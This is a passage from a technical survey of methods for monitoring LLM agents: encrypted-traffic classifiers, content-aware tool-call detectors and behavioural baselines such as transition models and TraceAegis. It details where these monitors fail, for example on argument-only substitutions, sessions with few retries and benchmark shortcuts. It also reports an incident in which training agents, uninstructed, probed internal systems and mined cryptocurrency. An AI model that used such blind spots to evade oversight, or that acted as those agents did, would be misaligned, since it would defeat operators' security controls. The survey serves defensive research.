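The misuse scenario has 416 sessions and three tasks. In one, the agent writes code for known attack techniques. In another, it tries to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running Python. In the third, it attacks Juice Shop, a practice website with deliberate security holes. Li and colleagues left out sessions in which the model simply refused.

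They tested 13 existing methods for analysing encrypted traffic. Five of these classify single connections, and eight come from research on recognising which website someone is visiting. The methods received packet headers, sizes, directions and timings, but not the IP addresses, so that a classifier couldn't memorise addresses instead of learning patterns of behaviour. The results therefore don't show how well a monitor could do if it also checked destinations.

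The risk test had 189 harmless and 20 harmful sessions. All 13 methods had an accuracy above 90%, but a detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 90.4% (189 of 209 sessions). Seven of the methods found fewer than half the harmful sessions. The table gives results for eight of the 13, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Harmful sessions flagged (of 20) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 189) |
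|---|---|---|---|
| Never raising an alarm | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba (same result) | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer (same result) | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |
| Tik-Tok | 98.1% | 16 or more | 4 or fewer |

AWF classified as many sessions correctly as a detector that does nothing. Tik-Tok, the most accurate method, made four errors in total, so its recall was at least 80%.

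There were only 20 harmful sessions, so each one changes recall by five percentage points. Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%, so its difference from Tik-Tok is weak evidence that either method is better. But the difference between finding five harmful sessions and finding 17 is too large to be explained by chance.

### Why some attacks are easier to find

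YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer found nearly all the web attacks but none of the malicious code generation or sandbox evasion. This makes sense, because an attack on a website sends its probes over the network. An agent scanning for weak points or trying many malicious inputs makes an unusual pattern of connections. An agent writing malware sends requests to a model and receives code in return, much like an agent writing anything else. (Since these four methods flagged only five or six harmful sessions each, the test probably included only about six web attacks.)

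Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse, so the other two kinds must leave some trace in the packets. Li and colleagues suggest that this trace may come from repeated attempts to get around security, additional model calls and changes of strategy, which were the main differences between harmful and ordinary coding sessions. If this is right, the better methods partly detect an agent struggling with an obstacle. An agent that wrote working malware at the first attempt might then be harder to detect, and one stuck on a difficult bug in legitimate code might look suspicious.

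How the methods combine evidence probably matters too. The four that missed the harmful coding classify each connection separately, then take an average or a majority vote. If every connection looks like ordinary coding, the session passes, even if the order of events was strange. Tik-Tok and the other more successful methods use a sequence of packets from the whole session. This difference can't fully explain the results, because AWF also uses the whole session and had the lowest recall reported. However, AWF uses only the directions of the first 3,000 packets, while Tik-Tok uses the direction and timing of 5,000.

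Scores may well be lower in practice. The same 20 tasks appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate scores. The sessions also ran in a controlled setting, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that timings may differ in real use. A better classifier won't always help, because no packet-level monitor can separate a harmful session from a harmless one if both produce the same packets.

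### Recognising scenarios and steps

A monitor that can't recognise harm directly might still check whether an agent is doing the right kind of work. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the 13 methods to sort the same 209 sessions into the five scenarios. Accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727. Always choosing the most common scenario, general questions, would have scored 0.344. The most accurate method, NetMamba, had missed 15 of the 20 harmful sessions, so a method that identifies the scenario well can still miss harm.

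The methods had most trouble separating general questions from scientific evidence. Across all methods, 35.1% of the evidence sessions were labelled as general questions, and 22.8% of the general questions as evidence. Both kinds of task involve searching, reading and writing an answer. The methods failed to use some differences in the traffic, such as connections lasting 59.5% longer on average in the evidence sessions.

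Li and colleagues also retrained eight of the methods on parts of the traffic. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.56 percentage points when the methods used only the traffic between agent and model, and fell by 4.31 points when that traffic was removed. Model calls are therefore the most informative part for this purpose. Removing the other traffic may help because these methods read only a fixed number of packets, and a large download early in a session could leave little room for the model calls. However, keeping only model calls would work poorly for detecting web attacks, which take place in the discarded traffic.

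The hardest test was to recognise each step of a session, such as a search or a file download. Li and colleagues sorted the steps into 47 groups. Eight methods labelled 2,101 steps, with accuracy ranging from 0.355 to 0.462. Labelling every step as a search would have scored 0.251. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each method's correct answers. The methods did badly on rare groups, some of which would interest a security team most. The test data had five steps labelled as exploit attempts and two as attempts to bypass a restriction.

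Some of the errors may come from the labels. An LLM wrote a short description of each step from the agent's log, and a clustering program grouped similar descriptions. When the program started from different random points, the groupings agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.51 where 1 means identical. But the researchers made the task easier by using the agent's log to mark where each step began, which a real monitor would have to infer from the packets.

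At present, packets are better for recognising the broad type of work an agent is doing than for reconstructing its specific actions. A packet-level monitor might detect that a bookkeeping agent had spent an hour on something resembling software development, but it would be unlikely to detect that the agent had read the wrong invoice.

### What packets show well

Packet-level monitoring is most useful when the size, timing or destination of the traffic is itself the problem, because the monitor then doesn't have to infer much about the task.

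**Unregistered agents.** A tap can record a connection to a model provider from any machine on the network, even if the agent bypasses the company's gateway. To recognise these connections, the monitor needs a list of AI services' addresses and names. The list in *Detecting Shadow AI* has 184 entries, including 25 for aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one service.

In the paper's experiment, two rules that used only the structure of programs and connections flagged all the behavioural twins, which are ordinary programs that behave like agents. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. This detector ran on the agents' machines, where it could link each connection to a program. A network tap can't do that, so it can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script that calls the same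 provider.

A tap also misses laptops that are away from the company network and agents whose model runs on the same machine. It may not reliably identify services that share addresses with unrelated websites. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server's name when a connection opens, although the address or an unencrypted lookup can still reveal it.

An unexpected destination is easiest to spot when the task calls for only a few destinations. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricts agents during training. Each task comes with a list of permitted services, and the system blocks all other traffic by address, port and protocol. In one example, an agent can download Python packages from PyPI but can't reach NPM, the equivalent for JavaScript. The list can change between stages of a task. The system doesn't need the content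 of messages or a record of past behaviour, because the task determines which services are permitted.

A list of permitted addresses would stop a bookkeeping agent from uploading invoices to an unknown server, but not from emailing them to the wrong person through the company's usual mail service, since that connection goes to a permitted address. The list would also be hard to write for a research agent that may need a hundred websites it can't name in advance.

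Someone looking for a way into a network often scans many machines or ports in quick succession, which is visible without reading any content. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent at Alibaba, describes a real example in which a cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this, and the researchers' first warning came from the firewall rather than their training measurements. The incident is good evidence that network monitoring can catch behaviour that an agent's operators haven't thought to look for, but a single case can't show how often it would miss such behaviour.

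Encryption barely changes a file's size, so a network tap can measure roughly how much data leaves. If a bookkeeping agent normally sends a few megabytes in a session and one night sends 20 gigabytes to a new address, that clearly warrants an alarm. Small thefts are harder to detect because agents upload a fair amount in ordinary use. The median request in Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' data comes to roughly 300 kilobytes of English text, and a password or a list of customers' names could fit inside one such request without making it noticeably longer.

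## Does reading the content of tool calls improve detection?

Reading the content of tool calls can improve detection a lot, especially when an attack changes what the calls contain but not which tools the agent uses. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) gave the same detector either the metadata of MCP tool calls or their text. On tasks absent from training, using the text instead of the metadata raised the detector's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.917. Some of this gain may come from attack text that recurs throughout the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on attacks that nobody has recorded before.

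### Two descriptions of the same tool call

Zavrak's detectors classify a session after it has finished, using the tool calls and responses that a gateway could record. In the metadata version, three things describe each call:

- the tool's name
- a hash of the arguments, which is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from their text
- the length of the response, up to a limit of 10,000 characters

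The hash contains very little information. Identical arguments always give the same number, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. If an attacker replaced Dana's address in the bookkeeping agent's `send_email` call, the hash might change from 0.41 to 0.87, but it would change just as unpredictably whenever the monthly invoice total differed.

The content version uses sentence embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a small language model calculates from a piece of text. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, such as "the payment is late" and "this invoice is overdue". Zavrak used a general-purpose model to turn each call's arguments into 384 numbers and its response into another 384. The model received only the first 512 characters of each text, so a hidden instruction at the bottom of a long invoice would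 not affect the response's vector.

Sessions vary in length, so a detector has to combine the vectors of however many calls there are. One of Zavrak's detectors was GraphSAGE, a neural network that works on graphs. Each call is a point in the graph, with a link to the next call. There is also a link between two calls if text from one call's response reappears in the other's arguments, as when an agent lists a folder and then opens one of the files. GraphSAGE mixes each call's numbers with those of its neighbours, does this again, and then takes the average and the maximum over the whole session. A final classifier turns the result into a score. (Since some of the links depend on the text of responses, even the metadata version uses a little content.)

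Zavrak gave XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the average and maximum of the original embeddings. This simpler input included no links, so XGBoost had no information about the order of the calls.

### How much the text helped

The main test used *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks such as checking a calendar or searching a database. Its attacks replace a tool's arguments, its response or both. For example, an attack might swap one file path for another, or change "true" to "false" in the result of a safety check. Zavrak had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. He trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 16 tasks. Zavrak repeated this with three random seeds.

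GraphSAGE's AUROC with metadata was low, at 0.640, and varied widely over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. With content, the standard deviation was 0.018. At the default threshold, the content version flagged 77% of the attacked sessions and 11% of the harmless ones.

XGBoost did better still, with an AUROC of 0.975, and flagged 93% of attacked sessions and 7% of harmless ones. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, matched GraphSAGE's 0.917 using the same averaged embeddings as XGBoost. On this benchmark, the choice of input mattered much more than the graph.

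Metadata did badly partly because of how RAS-Eval's attacks work. If an attack replaces only a file path, the tool name stays the same and the hash is no help. Metadata should be more useful when an attack makes the agent take extra actions, and Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that it is. They used two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDrift (synthetic sessions) and AgentDojo (recorded runs of real models). Their metadata detector received the sequence of tool names and ten measurements, such as the number of calls and the length of the results. Another detector received embeddings of each call's name, arguments and result.

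| Training and test data | AUROC with metadata | AUROC with embeddings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval, new tasks (GraphSAGE) | 0.640 | 0.917 | Zavrak |
| AgentDrift, familiar tasks | 0.936 | 0.998 | Abbasi and colleagues |
| AgentDojo, new tasks | 0.840 | 0.956 | Abbasi and colleagues |
| Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | 0.513 | 0.481 | Abbasi and colleagues |

Reading the content improved detection whenever the training and test data came from the same benchmark, although the gain was much smaller on AgentDrift and AgentDojo. Zavrak concludes that metadata alone can't score much above 0.64 with any architecture. That seems right for RAS-Eval and these three kinds of metadata, but too strong as a general rule.

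### How a detector can memorise tasks

The low metadata score depends on how Zavrak divided the data. Researchers often assign sessions to training and test sets at random, so both sets contain sessions from the same tasks. Metadata scored 0.898 with this kind of split, but 0.640 when whole tasks were held out. The score for content fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.891. Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks.

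Recognising the task helps a detector because of how Fu and colleagues produced their attacks. They wrote harmful content for each tool's input and output, then combined these pieces in every possible way. A task with *n* tools therefore has up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacks, which is 3 for one tool, 15 for two and 63 for three. Zavrak's data have fewer than eight harmless sessions per task on average, so a session from a one-tool task is more likely to be harmless than an attack, while a session from a three-tool task is probably an attack. A detector that used only the task could rank the sessions fairly well without having learned anything about attacks.

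Zavrak attributes the 0.640 to GraphSAGE when comparing metadata with content, but to a graph attention network (GAT), a related model, when comparing the two splits. One of the labels may be wrong. The discrepancy probably doesn't matter much, because the gap between the splits is 26 points, while the models differed by at most 2.6 points when they used content.

The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a domain such as banking share the same tools, so the tools don't identify the task. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that counted only how often an agent called each tool, and it scored 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. Splitting by task is still a sensible precaution. *DriftNet* (2026) uses this split for its detector because tasks are the main thing that repeats in AgentDrift.

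ANT, the benchmark of packet traffic, could well be affected. Li and colleagues divided its sessions at random within each of the 20 tasks, and all the harmful sessions come from three tasks that have no harmless sessions. A detector that recognises the task can therefore classify every ANT session correctly, whereas in RAS-Eval recognising the task only improves its odds. The 3,114 ANT sessions also come from 659 exercises, nearly five sessions per exercise, so a detector may have trained on another run of an exercise that appears in the test set.

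The packets probably contain enough information for this. Pouryousef and colleagues found that encrypted traffic can reveal what kind of task a team of agents is doing, although they used different agents and tasks. But four of ANT's methods trained on both malicious code generation and sandbox evasion and detected no cases of either, so training on an attack does not always lead to memorisation.

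A better test would be to train a detector on two of the misuse tasks and test it on the third, together with harmless tasks that were also left out of training. Li and colleagues don't report a split by task, so it's hard to tell how much of Tik-Tok's success comes from recognising harm.

Zavrak's metadata come from inside the encrypted connection. They include tool names, which a network tap can't record, but leave out the timing, direction and destination of packets. Zavrak's 0.640 therefore doesn't show that packet-level monitoring is ineffective, and neither study compares the two kinds of monitor on the same sessions.

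### Where content falls short

Content was much less useful on ATBench (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 sessions. Zavrak's content detectors had AUROCs of 0.73–0.78. The best, a random forest (another method based on decision trees), found 61% of the harmful sessions and flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

ATBench is harder because it includes pairs of safe and unsafe sessions built from the same scenario. In the unsafe version, the agent does something harmful. In the safe version, either the risk is absent or the agent resists it or handles it properly. Suppose an invoice tells the bookkeeping agent to forward every file to an outside address. That instruction could appear in both versions, and the difference would be whether the agent obeyed. Averaging embeddings over the session will make the topic of the text easier to detect than the agent's response to it.

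The sessions are also short, with a median of two or three tool calls, so there is less text to classify them by. Even GPT-5.4, a large language model that was given the complete sessions, classified only 73.7% of them correctly.

A second weakness appeared in RAS-Eval when Zavrak separated the results by type of attack. These figures are for GraphSAGE with content in one of the three runs:

| What the attack changed | Sessions | Recall |
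|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

The detector missed 36 of the 57 attacks that changed only a tool's arguments. The 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 26–50%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the attacks are variations on one another. Still, recall was clearly lower than for the other types of attack.

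Sentence embeddings are poorly suited to detecting this kind of attack. They represent the general meaning of a text, and replacing one account number with another barely changes the meaning of a payment instruction, so the vector for a fraudulent payment may be well within the range of the vectors for ordinary ones. This is a serious gap for a bookkeeping agent, since one wrong account number is enough to send money to a thief. Comparing the account number with the supplier's entry in the accounts would be a better check.

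A detector can also have a good AUROC but perform poorly at the thresholds that companies need. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested two detectors that search the text returned by tools for prompt injection. Their AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.83, but at a 1% false positive rate they found only 0.5% and 2.1% of the attacks.

### Has the detector learned to recognise attacks?

Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. They did not build a baseline of one agent's normal behaviour. A company that starts monitoring a new agent may have plenty of harmless sessions but no attacks. A GAT trained on 1% of the labels had an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.800 with 10% and 0.944 with all of them. Pretraining it on unlabelled harmless sessions didn't help.

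The mix of sessions is also unrealistic. Attacks outnumber harmless sessions by more than six to one, so a detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 86%. The false positive rate is also less certain, because a test set of 20% of the tasks would have only about 120 harmless sessions.

Another possible shortcut is the identity of the model. The harmless sessions came from eight models, but every attack targeted one of them, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector might partly learn how that model writes. Zavrak checked whether metadata could distinguish GLM-4-Flash's harmless sessions from those of the other models, and the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Zavrak did not repeat the check with embeddings, which are more likely to capture a model's style. If they do, the comparison between content and metadata exaggerates the benefit of content.

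The repeated attack text is probably a bigger concern. Fu and colleagues wrote 58 sets of harmful content for 29 tools and reused them wherever a task called for the tool. Splitting by task keeps the test tasks out of training, but the same harmful arguments and responses can still appear in both the training and test data. XGBoost's score of 0.975 may therefore come partly from recognising text it saw in training. Zavrak could test this by also holding out some of the attack templates.

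A detector that uses the content of tool calls can do little better than chance on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on the words and word pairs in each session. Its AUROC was 0.999 when they trained and tested it on AgentDrift, and 0.996 when they did both on AgentDojo. It was 0.520 when they trained it on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo.

The wording of the benchmarks explains much of this. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits made almost no difference to the score, because many other words also distinguished the two groups. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of the successfully attacked sessions and none of the harmless ones. A rule that only searched for those phrases would have had an AUROC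 of 0.998.

Embeddings didn't solve the problem. A detector using them scored 0.481 on the new benchmark (last row of the earlier table), although the same type of detector reached 0.956 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definition of a successful attack, and it is unclear which difference matters most. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in classifiers of malicious prompts, where ordinary cross-validation overstated performance by 8–16 percentage points compared with holding out whole datasets.

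One remedy is to compare sessions that are identical except for the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this for probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations. In the standard test, position in the conversation and text lengths alone gave an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. When the comparison was with the same moment in the same task without the injection, position and lengths gave only 0.65–0.75.

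Adding such matched harmless cases to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an attack, made the probes much better. In familiar applications, the median share of matched injection-free cases that they wrongly flagged fell from 80% to 17%. A similar test for tool calls would run the same model on the same task with and without the altered argument. A detector then couldn't rely on differences in task or model, though the attack text would still need to vary.

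### Is the gain worth the loss of privacy?

The content that helps a detector is often a company's most sensitive data. The bookkeeping agent's tool-call arguments include names, addresses and sums of money, and the responses to `read_file` contain whole invoices. Zavrak acknowledges that where an organisation restricts access to content, the much weaker metadata version may be the only option.

Arguments can also contain more personal information than the tool needs. Li (2026) tested three models in *ToolMinimize* and found unnecessary sensitive data in 81–88% of tool calls under default prompts. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the share to 36–76%. A filter for names and card numbers can miss some of this data, such as the name of a cancer hospital, which can reveal a diagnosis. A company that stores every argument will therefore collect private details it did not intend to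 record.

Li's program reduces the exposure by rewriting arguments before they reach the tool, removing details or making them more general. In tests on 307 calls, it cut a measure of privacy exposure by 81–92% while keeping the arguments valid for the task. If the monitor recorded the rewritten calls, it would store less personal data too. However, rewriting can't remove an account number that a payment tool needs, and it might remove a detail that would have revealed an attack.

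A gateway could also calculate the embeddings as calls arrive and then delete the text. XGBoost would still work, since it only needs the vectors. GraphSAGE also needs the links between calls, so the gateway would have to work those out before deleting the text. Embeddings preserve some of the text's meaning, so the company should treat them as sensitive. An analyst who received an alarm would also have no text to check, which is a drawback when 7–11% of harmless sessions set off alarms.

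For an agent that can move money or send confidential files, the evidence favours inspecting the arguments and responses of tool calls, with strict limits on who can read them and how long the company keeps them. The case for inspecting them is weaker when an agent handles sensitive conversations but can do little damage with its tools. Storing users' prompts needs a separate justification. Prompts may help a monitor work out what the agent is supposed to be doing, but Zavrak's detectors improved from 0.640 to 0.917 using only tool calls and their responses.

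## How is a baseline learned from past behaviour?

A behavioural baseline needs only a record of an agent's ordinary work. Zavrak's detectors, by contrast, learned from thousands of labelled attacks, which most companies don't have for their own agents. The monitor summarises the record of ordinary work, for example as an average number of tool calls or a list of usual sequences, and scores new sessions by how badly they fit the summary. The record should contain no attacks, because the monitor will treat anything in it as normal.

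### Counts and rates

The simplest baseline is a short list of numbers for each agent. For the bookkeeping agent, it might include the average number of tool calls per session, requests per hour and emails to new addresses, and how much each varies. A z-score works well for a quantity that varies fairly evenly around its average, such as session length.

Z-scores work badly for rare events. Suppose the agent emails a new address in one session out of 50. The average is 0.02 per session and the standard deviation is 0.14, so every such email has a z-score of 7, even though an agent with ten sessions a day will send one about once a working week. It makes more sense to record how often rare events happen and use that probability directly.

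Another simple method is to list the pairs that have occurred before, such as an agent and an address, and flag any new pair. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* combined this with checks for unusual volumes in a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 log events a day. The simulation has no LLM agents, but a monitor could apply the same methods to an agent's logs. After 12 hours of learning, the baselines found 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. A sequence model, which flagged events that seldom followed the two before them, found 58% but raised 14,000 false alarms a day, probably because the order of events on a busy network varies too much.

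How finely a baseline divides the data also matters. In the same simulation, the detectors missed thefts in which someone read an unusual volume of data from one system. Adding a separate baseline for each user, database table and hour of the day caught 29 of 39. A large read might be normal for the payroll table at the end of the working day but not for the customer table at night, and a single average for the user would hide the difference. However, each finer baseline is learned from less data.

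### Which action comes next?

Counts leave out the order of actions. A transition model, also called a Markov chain, adds it by storing how often each action followed each other action. Suppose an agent that summarises documents has read 1,000 files, and the log shows what it did after each one:

| Next action | Times | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 900 | 0.900 | 0.15 bits |
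| Run a search | 98 | 0.098 | 3.35 bits |
| Send an email | 2 | 0.002 | 8.97 bits |

Surprise is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability, so each extra bit means the step was half as likely. The email is about as surprising as nine heads in a row from a fair coin, though it may still be harmless. The same step can be much less surprising for another agent. The bookkeeping agent read three invoices and then sent an email. If all its sessions looked like that, an email would follow one in three file reads, and the surprise would be only 1.6 bits.

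To score a whole session, the monitor has to combine the surprise of its steps, and each way has a drawback. The average surprise after a file read in the table is 0.48 bits, so 100 such steps add up to about 48 bits, far more than one odd email adds. A threshold on the total would mostly flag long sessions. Averaging over the steps avoids this but dilutes single events, since one email among 100 steps raises the average only from 0.48 to 0.57 bits. Scoring the session by its most surprising step is better for catching a single odd action, but long sessions contain more odd actions by chance. There is an 18% chance that at least one of 100 file reads is followed by an email.

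### Smoothing and memory

A model based on raw counts gives any step missing from the log a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. This is a poor estimate, because rare steps are often missing by chance. If an email follows 0.2% of file reads, a log of 500 reads has a 37% chance of containing no example.

The usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number, normally 1, to every count. If an action occurred *n* times, the next action followed it *c* times, and there are *k* possible next actions, the smoothed probability is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + *k*). With 1,000 file reads and 20 possible next actions, the email after a read now has a surprise of 8.4 bits, and an action that never followed a read has a surprise of 10 bits. The surprise of the summary barely changes, at 0.18 bits.

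Smoothing has much more effect when there is little data. Suppose the log has only ten file reads, nine of them followed by a summary. A summary then has a surprise of 1.6 bits and an unseen action only 4.9, so the scores barely separate usual actions from unseen ones. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which builds a transition model from every tool call its agents made, leaves out any starting action with fewer than 20 occurrences.

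Some transitions are impossible, not just rare, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds the extra count only to those that make sense in the setting. For example, a car that has crashed can't then arrive at its destination, so that transition gets no extra count.

A basic transition model also predicts each action from only the one before it. Suppose an agent often searches the web after reading a file, and often sends an email after a search. If it reads a confidential file, searches and then emails, each transition looks ordinary even if the agent has never done all three in a row. A model that uses the previous two actions would detect this, but it needs far more data because it has more probabilities to estimate. With 20 possible actions, a one-step model has 380 and a two-step model has 7,600.

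To decide whether the longer memory is worthwhile, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits both models and compares them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each probability the model has to estimate. If the one-step model has the lower AIC, the longer memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra probabilities. The paper also tests whether the probabilities stay the same throughout a session. An agent might search often at the start of a task and rarely at the end, so an average over the whole session would be misleading. The paper aims to predict whether agents will finish their tasks, and its main validation uses controlled simulations, so it doesn't show how well such a model detects attacks.

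### Setting the threshold

A company with no examples of attacks can use harmless sessions to set the alarm threshold. It scores sessions that it didn't use to build the baseline and sets the threshold above 99% of their scores. About 1% of future harmless sessions should then set off an alarm, if the agent keeps behaving the same way. This method needs a fair number of sessions, because with only 100 the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

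If the company does have examples of attacks, it can instead set the threshold to catch a chosen share of them, but new attacks may score lower. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks used to train a model of tool sequences. The same threshold flagged only 68% of new attacks from the same benchmark.

ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues, instead sets a threshold on the estimated chance that an agent will never reach an unsafe state. They fitted a transition model to a simulated household agent run by GPT-4o-mini. In their example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, a probability of 17%. An expert marked certain states as unsafe, such as the stove being on unattended, and the model estimates from any point the chance that the agent will never reach one. If the estimate is below the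 threshold, for example 86% when the threshold is 90%, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

These warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. Unlike a threshold on surprise, this method flags dangerous steps even when they are common, and doesn't flag safe steps just because they are rare. However, someone must list the dangers in advance.

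### TraceAegis: splitting sessions into units

An agent often takes different routes through the same task, as in Mehta's experiment, and a transition model will flag the less common ones as suspicious. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by breaking sessions into pieces that stay the same even if their order changes.

Their main example is a clinic's agent, which takes a patient's description of their symptoms, finds the right departments and fetches a checklist from each. A gateway records the order of the tool calls with their inputs and outputs. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It works in five steps:

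1. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels using past harmless sessions. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has held in any session. The tool that lists valid symptoms comes first and the one that recommends departments comes second, so they get levels 1 and 2. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort might get the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one, or the other way round, so both of these tools belong on level 3. The program adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the sessions.
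2. It splits each session into short units that contain one tool from each level. This patient's session becomes "symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "symptoms, recommendation, psychiatry", whichever checklist came first.
3. An LLM turns each unit into a rule with conditions, such as "if the patient has knee pain, suggest orthopaedics". It then merges the rules for units with the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become reasons to suggest orthopaedics.
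4. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis checks its structure by splitting it in the same way and looking for units it hasn't recorded before. An agent that fetched the orthopaedics checklist before looking up the symptoms would fail this check.
5. If the structure is familiar, an LLM checks the meaning by comparing the details of each unit with the conditions in its rule. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structure check but fail this one.

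The levels are only as good as the past sessions they are learned from. If the agent had always fetched the psychiatry checklist after another department's checklist, the program would put psychiatry on level 4 and treat it as a later stage of the work.

The meaning check is also lenient. Its prompt tells the LLM to accept a set of conditions if at least one item matches, and to ignore extra items that don't affect the main behaviour. This allows for new wording, such as "chest discomfort" instead of "chest pain". But if the bookkeeping agent made a payment with the right supplier name and the wrong account number, the name might be enough for a match.

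### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of tools, for instance because the agent searched for sensitive files. The other half were meant to have a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

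They ran TraceAegis with five LLMs and also asked each LLM to find the abnormal sessions without it. The table gives the F1 scores.

| LLM | Clinic, LLM alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, LLM alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
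| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved the score in all ten comparisons. The largest gain was on purchasing sessions with familiar sequences, where GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of 150 abnormal sessions without TraceAegis and 130 with it. All five LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model working alone might close some of the gap.

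The published scores imply that the test included about 300 harmless sessions, which presumably left 1,000 for learning. In the clinic scenario with GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis found 291 of the 300 abnormal sessions and flagged about 23 harmless ones, while the LLM alone found 233 and flagged about six harmless ones. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found more abnormal sessions than the LLM alone and flagged fewer harmless ones.

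Most of the benefit comes from splitting the sessions. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels and had the LLM write rules from whole sessions, the F1 score in the clinic scenario fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Half the test sessions were abnormal, so flagging every session would have scored 0.667, which is higher than GPT-OSS-120B's score. The rules had become muddled. For example, one rule mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left the oncology visit out of one of its conditions.

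Removing the rules but keeping the levels lowered the scores much less, to 0.892 and 0.908. With GPT-OSS-120B, this version still found 276 of the 300 abnormal sessions, including at least 126 of the 150 that were supposed to have familiar sequences. A check of structure alone should miss those, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. Perhaps the sequences were less familiar than intended. These sessions had 6.6 tool calls on average, compared with 4.7 for harmless ones, so even a simple count of calls might have found some of them.

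Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. This agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks its findings by running the software and writes a report. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made it write the report before checking its findings. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 sequence anomalies that the company's testers had planted, or 94%. Liu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is recall. They give no false positive rate for the company's ordinary sessions, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the security team would have had to handle.

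All three agents follow a fixed workflow, which suits the method well. It may find few stable units in a general-purpose agent that debugs a program in the morning and plans a trip in the afternoon. Zavrak also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, which in practice means a set of sessions from that agent that someone has confidently judged harmless. In an audit of eleven evaluations, Abbasi and colleagues note that the TraceAegis test had roughly equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions and didn't include a change of tasks or tools.

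### LumiMAS: reconstructing normal sessions

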